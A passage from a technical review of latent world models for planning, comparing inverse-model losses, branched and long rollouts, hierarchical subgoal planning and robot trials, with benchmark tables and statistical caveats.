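$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(-\|\hat a_i - a_i\|^2/\kappa)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(-\|\hat a_i - a_j\|^2/\kappa)}$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how strongly the loss favours the closest action. A collapsed encoder gives the same output for every transition, so it cannot do better than chance, and its loss is at least $\log N$, or about 4.6 with 100 candidates.

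Boylan and Hokamp used the same weight for all tasks and trained three models for each method. OGBench-Scene adds a drawer, a window and buttons to the cube task.

| Task | LeWM | Squared error | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 85.5% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| Reacher | 68.8% | 31.0% | 68.3% |
| PushT | 93.2% | 85.5% | 86.7% |
| OGBench-Cube | 66.2% | 79.3% | 78.8% |
| OGBench-Scene | 58.0% | 75.3% | 80.0% |

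The average on Reacher is low because two of the three squared-error models collapsed, succeeding in 11.5% and 13.5% of episodes, while the third succeeded in 68%. No contrastive model collapsed. On Scene, a random policy succeeded in 52% of episodes in a single run of 50, so LeWM was barely better than random actions.

In *Delta-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead change the input of the inverse model. They give it only the difference between two latent states five model steps apart, $z_{t+5} - z_t$, and train it to recover all five actions between them. They argue that an inverse model given both full states could rely on cues in a single state that happen to correlate with certain actions. With the same loss weight for all four tasks, Delta-JEPA beat LeWM on each, for example by 100% to 74.9% on TwoRoom and 79.3% to 64.1% on the cube task.

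The evidence for using differences is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues gave the inverse model both full states, success on PushT fell from 89.1% to 76.5%, with smaller drops elsewhere. Shi and colleagues found the opposite on PushT with 24 visual styles, where success was 77.2% with full states and 65.8% with differences. Their three difference models varied so much, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points, that this gap could be due to chance. They also kept LeWM's penalty and recovered the action for only one model step. Single-state cues explained little in their full-state model, since a new network recovered actions much less well from either latent state alone than from the difference between the two.

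LeWM's success rate on TwoRoom ranges from 75% to 89% across these studies, so the methods' scores can't be ranked against each other. Within each study, the most consistent gain is on the cube task, at 25 points for SMWM, 15 for Delta-JEPA, 13 for the contrastive loss, and 10 for both Shi and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, who kept LeWM's penalty. The exception is Strohm and colleagues, who trained on enlarged low-resolution images and saw both of their versions fail in more than 90% of episodes. On PushT, the results range from a drop of 7.7 points to a gain of 15 with one visual style.

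### What an inverse-model loss can miss

An encoder can minimize the inverse-model loss without keeping the whole state. Suppose an agent in a long corridor can move one cell left, stay, or move one cell right, and the encoder keeps only the remainder of the cell number divided by 3. Each action changes the remainder differently, so the inverse model recovers every action, and the forward model predicts the next remainder perfectly. Both losses are zero, but cells 1 and 301 have the same latent state, so a planner cannot tell which one it has reached.

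Multi-step inverse models address this weakness by inferring the first action from states several steps apart. If the agent is ten cells further right after ten steps, it must have moved right every time, which the remainder alone doesn't reveal. Ivashkov and colleagues note that these methods provably recover the controllable part of the state in some settings with finitely many states, but that the proofs don't cover continuous states and actions. Shi and colleagues cite later work from 2024, in which Levine and colleagues found cases where multi-step inverse models also fail and added a forward model to correct them.

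The loss also does little to make the encoder keep variables that actions seldom affect. In PushT, most actions move the agent without turning the block, although the task requires the right orientation. Boylan and Hokamp found that a linear readout explained 79% of the variation in orientation for LeWM and 51% for both the squared-error and contrastive models. Ivashkov and colleagues found a similar gap, with 93% for LeWM and 66% for SMWM. A small nonlinear network raised these figures to 99% and 88%, so SMWM still encoded much of the information that the linear readout missed.

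In a button puzzle, Boylan and Hokamp found that a linear readout recovered the buttons' states almost perfectly from LeWM but no better than chance from the contrastive model. LeWM succeeded in 50% of episodes and the contrastive model in 34%. On a larger puzzle, the rates were 52% and 26%. These are single training runs with 50 episodes each, but the readouts support the explanation. Many different arm movements can press the same button, so the button's state is little help in identifying which movement the arm made.

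A variable that the agent cannot control, such as the position of a moving obstacle, may still matter to the plan, and SMWM's encoder might drop it as it dropped the random dot. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their loss may discard information needed for later tasks, though they regard the focus on controllable variables as an advantage. The encoder might also keep a variable that no action affects. For example, if the recorded policy always acted in a certain way when a light was on, the light would help the inverse model predict the action.

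### Lower rollout error or better-separated plans

An inverse-model loss could improve planning by making rollouts more accurate, or by moving the outcomes of different plans further apart so that the same errors change the plans' ranking less often. Suppose the true latent costs of two plans differ by 0.1, and the errors in their predicted costs are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The planner then ranks the plans correctly 64% of the time. If the encoder raised the difference to 0.5 and the errors stayed the same, the planner would rank them correctly 96% of the time.

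Strohm and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that rollouts became more accurate. They divided the error of a ten-step rollout on SLIM by the distance the true latent state moves in one step. Predicting no change gives a ratio of about 10. LeWM's ratio was 12.4, and the inverse-model loss lowered it to between 1.6 and 1.7. But the loss changed the encoder as well as the predictions. LeWM's latent states hardly reflected the moving objects, so its ratio was high partly because there was little meaningful motion to predict.

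With a larger encoder, lowering the ratio was not enough for good planning. The inverse-model loss reduced the ratio from 28.4 to 2.1, but the planner still succeeded in only 3.3% of trials. This model's latent states located the objects with an error of 72 pixels instead of 15.

Shi and colleagues tested whether the model's predictions ranked candidate plans correctly. They executed the plans, encoded the real outcomes with the same model and compared the resulting costs with the predicted ones. On PushT with 24 visual styles, the rank correlation over five model steps was about 0.16 without the loss and 0.40 with it. The improvement could come from smaller errors, larger differences between the plans, or both.

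On OGBench-Scene, the contrastive model's planning success rate was 22 points higher than LeWM's, even though its relative error was also higher. Boylan and Hokamp report a final one-step squared error of about 0.002 for the contrastive model and 0.004 for LeWM. But the contrastive model's latent states had a standard deviation of only 0.24, compared with 0.99 for LeWM, so its error relative to their variance was about eight times as high. These are one-step errors during training, so they don't show how the two models compare over a full rollout.

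Better latent distances may explain part of the gains. Ivashkov and colleagues placed goals further away but kept the planner's five-step horizon, so the rollouts were no longer than before. SMWM's success rate stayed nearly constant on TwoRoom and the cube task, while LeWM's fell sharply on TwoRoom. SMWM's latent states in TwoRoom form a map of the two rooms, which may make the latent distance to a remote goal more informative. The benefit was much smaller for Boylan and Hokamp, whose squared-error model had a 28% success rate when the goal was 100 steps away, compared with 17% for LeWM. They had not tuned the loss weight for that task.

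The loss could also slow compounding error itself. In Ivashkov and colleagues' dot images, each action shifted the latent state by nearly the same amount wherever the dot was, so the forward model was close to $f(z, a) = z + \rho(a)$, where $\rho(a)$ is the shift for action $a$. For a model of exactly this form, the constant $K$ in the Lipschitz bound is 1, so the bound grows only linearly. Contact makes this form less plausible in PushT, where the effect of a push depends on where the block is. The improvement from 53% to 83% at twice the trained horizon is consistent with slower growth in rollout errors, but Strohm and colleagues measured only how far the predicted states moved on PushT, so the cause remains uncertain.

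## Shorter rollouts, subgoals and replanning, in simulation and on robots

A planner can limit compounding prediction errors without a better encoder or longer training. It can predict fewer steps ahead, cover more time with each prediction, or observe the world and replan more often. Each of these methods makes the result depend less on the model and more on another part of the system.

### Branched rollouts

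Methods that train a policy inside a learned model once started most rollouts from the task's opening states. Learning about the end of a long task then required a rollout long enough to get there. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, removed this link between the length of the task and the length of the rollout. Their method, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), is a form of background planning:

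1. Run the current policy in the real environment and store the states it visits.
2. Train an ensemble of forward models on the stored data.
3. Draw stored states at random, and from each one roll the current policy out in the model for $k$ steps.
4. Train the policy on these imagined steps, then repeat.

Rollouts of a few steps can together cover the whole task because they start from stored states, some of which come from late in the task. They are called branched rollouts because each one splits off from a real trajectory partway along.

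Janner and colleagues bound how far the policy's true return can fall short of the return that the branched rollouts suggest. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the difference between the current policy and the one that collected the data, and $\epsilon_m$ the model's error under the current policy, both in total variation. After combining terms, the bound is

$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\,\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k\,\epsilon_m\right]$$

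The first term comes from starting in states that an older policy chose, and it shrinks as the rollout gets longer. The second comes from model error, and it grows. Going from $k$ to $k+1$ steps reduces the first term by $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ and increases the second by $\epsilon_m$, so another step helps as long as $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_m$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_\pi = 0.1$, the best length is 11 steps for $\epsilon_m = 0.09$ and 69 steps for $\epsilon_m = 0.05$. If $\epsilon_m$ is above 0.1, the best length is zero, which means not using the model.

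This version assumes that the model's error under the current policy is known. In a more cautious version, Janner and colleagues allow that error to grow by $2\epsilon_\pi$ as the policy changes. Each extra step then adds more to the error bound than it removes, so the best rollout length is zero however accurate the model is. They could justify using the model only by measuring how its error grew as the policy changed. The error grew more slowly when the model had more training data.

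In simulation, MBPO controlled a four-legged "ant" as well after 300,000 real steps as a standard model-free method did after 3 million. On a one-legged hopper, lengthening the rollouts from one step to 15 during training worked best, but one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were fairly accurate but trained a worse policy, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. Holland and colleagues had found one-step rollouts nearly worthless on Atari games, even when the model was an exact copy of the game, so the hopper result doesn't carry over to every task.

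### Three-step search with a terminal value

In TD-MPC2, Hansen and colleagues also use short rollouts for search, scoring each plan by three imagined rewards plus a terminal value. If every step earns the same reward and the discount factor is 0.99, the terminal value makes up 97% of the score and the three rewards only 3%, so an error in that value carries over almost fully into the score. The original TD-MPC, described in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), starts with a one-step horizon and extends it to full length early in training, because the model is inaccurate at first and would otherwise have too much influence on the plan.

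Chang and colleagues had shown that search can inflate such values. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, lower the terminal value where an ensemble of value functions disagrees:

$$V(\hat z_H) = \bar Q(\hat z_H) - \eta(u)\,u$$

Here $\bar Q$ is the average of two value functions drawn at random, and $u$ is the standard deviation across the ensemble. The weight $\eta$ rises towards 0.5 when $u$ is large compared with its recent values. Removing this penalty from the full method, PL-MPC, lowered the average return from 387 to 206 on a humanoid balancing task and from 466 to 296 on a hurdle course. PL-MPC had gained most on these two tasks. Each average comes from three training runs, and the full method's standard deviation was 200 or more on both tasks. PL-MPC scored lower than the method it extends on five of 13 humanoid tasks.

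Rolling the model out further to depend less on the value function may have limited benefit. Boyalakuntla and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Palenicek and colleagues in which longer rollouts brought diminishing gains in value training, even with exact dynamics.

### The case for long rollouts

In offline learning, the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot try an action to find out whether its estimated value is too high, so overestimates persist. Most offline methods respond with short rollouts and a penalty on unfamiliar actions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) drops the penalty and uses rollouts of hundreds of steps.

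Their value function learns from $H$ imagined rewards plus $\gamma^H$ times its own estimate at the end of the rollout. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate in that final value is scaled to 97% of its size in a three-step rollout, 53% in a 64-step rollout and 8% in a 256-step rollout. A longer rollout therefore relies less on a value estimate that may be badly inflated and more on predicted rewards, which helps if those predictions are good enough.

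NEUBAY limits error growth in its rollouts in several ways. An ensemble of 100 forward models predicts each step, and the rollout stops when their predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Layer normalisation rescales the network's internal features to a fixed size, which limits how far one prediction can move the state. The predicted state can then drift at most linearly with the number of steps, although it may still drift in the wrong direction. Without the normalisation, predicted states on one dataset diverged after about ten steps.

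NEUBAY scored an average of 80.1 on 12 simulated locomotion datasets. When Ni and colleagues stopped rollouts earlier, at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the dataset instead of the maximum, the score fell to 22.5 and the estimated values rose far above the actual returns. Reducing the ensemble to five models lowered the score to 65.9.

The short rollouts failed in a method that had no other protection against overestimation. The best method with a penalty scored 83.6 on the same datasets, so the result does not count against short rollouts in general. NEUBAY also did poorly on data that covered a narrow range of behaviour, and it scored 28.8 on mazes with sparse rewards, where the best model-based alternative scored 64.9. Ni and colleagues did not use long rollouts for search at decision time, where a planner would pick whichever of many candidates looked best.

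### Sixty steps in six blocks

A planner that has to look far ahead can make fewer predictions if each one covers more time. Over 60 control steps, a one-step model makes 60 predictions, 59 of them from its own output, while a model that predicts ten steps at once makes six, five of them from its own output.

Fewer predictions don't guarantee a smaller error. Let $e$ be the largest error of the one-step model and $E$ that of the block model, and suppose the system stretches any gap by 10% per step. Ten steps then stretch it by a factor of $1.1^{10} \approx 2.59$. By the Lipschitz bound, the errors after 60 steps are at most

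$$e\,\frac{1.1^{60}-1}{1.1-1} \approx 3{,}035\,e \qquad\text{and}\qquad E\,\frac{2.59^{6}-1}{2.59-1} \approx 190\,E$$

The block model has the lower bound if $E$ is below about $16e$, which is also the bound for ten chained one-step predictions. If earlier errors don't grow as they carry forward, the bounds are $60e$ for the one-step model and $6E$ for the block model, so $E$ must be below $10e$. If the errors are also independent and partly cancel, the typical errors are about $7.7e$ and $2.4E$, and $E$ must be below about $3.2e$. In all three cases, the block model has the lower bound or typical error only if one long prediction is better than ten chained one-step predictions.

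*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared a chain of one-step predictions with a single long prediction on recordings of robot arms. The chain was more accurate up to one second ahead, but the single prediction had a lower error beyond 1.5 seconds. The chain needed 16 predictions to reach two seconds.

As with direct multi-step predictors, each prediction takes many actions as input. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) argues that skipping frames this way shortens the rollout but enlarges the action space, and does not make unreliable predictions more reliable.

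### Planning at two time scales

The hierarchical planner in that work, HWM, compresses the actions. An action encoder $A$ turns all the actions between two waypoints, $m$ steps apart, into a short vector called a macro-action. Two forward models share one encoder for observations. The low-level model $F_1$ predicts one step from one action, and the high-level model $F_2$ predicts the next waypoint from a macro-action. Their basic training losses are

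$$L_1 = \|F_1(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1}\|_1, \qquad L_2 = \|F_2(z_t, A(a_t,\dots,a_{t+m-1})) - z_{t+m}\|_1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences. Some versions add a rollout loss.

At planning time, the high-level search looks for macro-actions $l_1, \dots, l_H$ whose predicted end is closest to the goal. The first waypoint along that plan, $\tilde z_1$, becomes the subgoal for the low-level search over ordinary actions:

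$$\min_{l_1,\dots,l_H} \|F_2(l_1,\dots,l_H;\, z_0) - z_g\|_1, \qquad \min_{a_0,\dots,a_{h-1}} \|F_1(a_0,\dots,a_{h-1};\, z_0) - \tilde z_1\|_1$$

The agent executes the start of the low-level plan, observes, and plans again. In mazes, the high-level model trained on 60-step windows split into six blocks of ten, with each macro-action representing a block's ten actions as eight numbers. Giving the high-level model the ten original actions instead lowered success on the longest mazes from 83% to 37%.

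The table compares single-level planners with HWM built on the same kind of low-level model.

| Task | Single level | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| PushT, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| PushT, 50 steps | 55% | 78% |
| PushT, 75 steps | 17% | 61% |
| Mazes, medium distance | 84% | 95% |
| Mazes, long distance | 44% | 83% |
| Franka arm, move a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Franka arm, move a box | 0% | 60% |
| Franka arm, open or close a drawer | 29% | 71% |

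HWM has more parameters than the single-level model, but enlarging the single-level model didn't close the gap, and on PushT it made planning worse. The 39-point gain on long mazes may overstate HWM's advantage, because single-level planners reached 59–63% on them in the paper's separate comparison of model sizes.

### Subgoals that exploit the high-level model

The high-level search can exploit its model just as an ordinary search can. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, added a high level to LeWM and left the original model unchanged. On PushT with the goal 50 steps away, success fell from 52.7% to 38.7%. When they supplied real intermediate states from the recordings as subgoals, it rose to 73.3%, so the low level could do its part. (Alrasheed and colleagues had seen expert subgoals raise success from 30% to 76%.)

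CEM went wrong by finding macro-action vectors that appeared to end almost exactly at the goal but passed through a useless intermediate state. With recorded macro-actions, the squared error of the predicted waypoints was 0.081 at the first waypoint and 0.216 at the second. With the macro-actions that CEM chose, it was 0.347 at the first and only 0.011 at the second. Many of these vectors probably correspond to no real sequence of actions, because the model had only received macro-actions computed from recordings.

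Caselli and colleagues then restricted the search to small changes around recorded macro-actions, much like the data-informed proposals for ordinary actions. They also tried planning once at the high level and following the subgoals in order.

| Planner on PushT | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM, single level | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Two levels, unrestricted search | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Two levels, search near recorded macro-actions | 48.7% | 32.7% |
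| The same, with the high-level plan fixed at the start | 64.0% | 22.0% |

HWM has a similar safeguard, which clips each coordinate of a macro-action to between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of recent training values. Its larger model may also partly explain its much better PushT results.

Other methods drop the high-level search. *FF-JEPA* (2026) trains a network on successful demonstrations to predict the next subgoal, without needing the actions. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (2026) keeps HWM's high-level model and trains a small network to supply its input. This removes the search that exploited the model's errors, but a learned subgoal can still be wrong where training data are sparse. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) instead predicts where whole policies lead and searches over sequences of policies. It reports large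 gains on long tasks, but it requires training the policies first.

### Skipping ahead to discard bad candidates

*SkipWorld* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses long predictions to save time. It starts from NWM, a diffusion model that predicts what a mobile robot's camera will see, and trains that model on its own rollouts. A student model then learns to jump two, four or eight frames ahead and match the end of the first model's rollout.

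For each decision, the planner evaluates 120 candidate paths over eight frames, or two seconds. NWM rolls each path out three times, which takes $120 \times 8 \times 3 = 2{,}880$ predictions. In SkipWorld, the student scores each path with one jump, and the step-by-step model then runs three full rollouts of each of the 20 best, for a total of $120 + 20 \times 8 \times 3 = 600$ predictions.

Planning time fell from 2,220 to 834 seconds per decision, and the average distance between chosen and recorded paths fell from 3.33 to 3.19. The jumps account for only part of this improvement, since planning with the step-by-step model in both passes took 992 seconds and gave an average distance of 3.20. The fully trained NWM's published average is 3.04, but Yang and colleagues retrained their own baseline because they had only a low-resolution subset of one of the four datasets.

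The student receives the sum of the eight actions, which hides their order. Driving forward and then turning can have the same sum as turning and then driving forward, but the robot ends up in a different place. If the student discards a good path for this reason, the second pass cannot recover it. Keeping five paths instead of 20 raised the error to 3.25.

### What new observations can correct

Replanning replaces the predicted state with an encoding of the agent's current observation, which removes the accumulated state error except for any error the encoder makes. In the example above, with $e = 0.01$, the bound on the error is 30 after 60 steps and 0.06 after five, so an agent that observes every five steps never acts on a badly outdated state. But if each new search looks 60 steps ahead, the predicted outcomes it compares still contain up to 60 steps of error.

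Replanning also can't help if the planner ranks the plans wrongly every time. For example, if a robot arm has to fetch a cup before moving it to the position in the goal image, the planner can rank that detour below moving the empty gripper straight to the position, and still do so at the next observation.

In HWM's robot trials, the single-level planner replanned after every action and failed all 100 attempts to move a cup or a box. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* then gave it a hand-made image of the grasp as an intermediate goal, and it succeeded in 80% of trials with each object using the same forward model. The model could evidently predict the movements well enough. Because the image also shortened the distance each search had to cover, the trials don't show whether the score or the six-step horizon caused the failures, but replanning from new observations fixed neither.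 *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes a similar limit in TwoRoom, where extra steps stopped a planner with an accurate model from moving away from distant goals but did not get it to them.

Replanning too often can lower success. Caselli and colleagues report that fixing the high-level plan at the start raised success by 15 points for goals 50 steps away, perhaps because replanning kept changing the subgoal. But for goals 75 steps away, it lowered success by 11 points, because the planner could not correct a bad plan.

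### Trials on robots

A robot's surroundings can change while the planner searches, whereas a simulator usually pauses. This delay did little harm in the HWM and V-JEPA 2-AC trials because the cups and drawers stayed still during planning. SkipWorld takes about 14 minutes to plan two seconds of driving. Yang and colleagues evaluated it on recorded journeys, so its plans never controlled a robot.

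Robots also have less information than a simulator can provide. HWM's arm had only one camera image and its gripper's position, and the paper attributes many of its failures to misjudged depth and near misses. Contact adds movements that are hard to predict, and can break objects. The robot destroyed the drawer during tests of a competing policy, so two other policies were never tested on that task.

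Boyalakuntla and colleagues tested PL-MPC and the method it extends on a task in which a KUKA arm has to place a wrench over a nut on an upright bolt, and touching the nut can turn it. They trained both methods entirely in simulation. In 200 simulated episodes, PL-MPC succeeded in 81.0% and the older method in 67.5%. On the real arm, with the nut size used in training, the rates were 74.2% and 61.3%.

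The real difference is 23 successes against 19, in 31 trials each, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (57–86% and 44–76%). On two unfamiliar nut sizes, with 15 trials each, PL-MPC had one more success on one size and two more on the other. If the true rates were 74% and 61%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 200 trials per method. Each method was also tested with only one trained policy, so even 200 trials could not show whether another training run would give the same order.

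HWM's 50 trials with the cup repeat ten arrangements of start and goal five times each, so they provide less evidence than 50 independent trials would. HWM succeeded in at least four of the five trials for seven arrangements, and at most once for each of the other three. Counting arrangements instead of trials widens the 95% interval around the 70% success rate from 55–82% to 35–93%. HWM's advantage over the single-level planner, which failed in all ten arrangements, is still clear.
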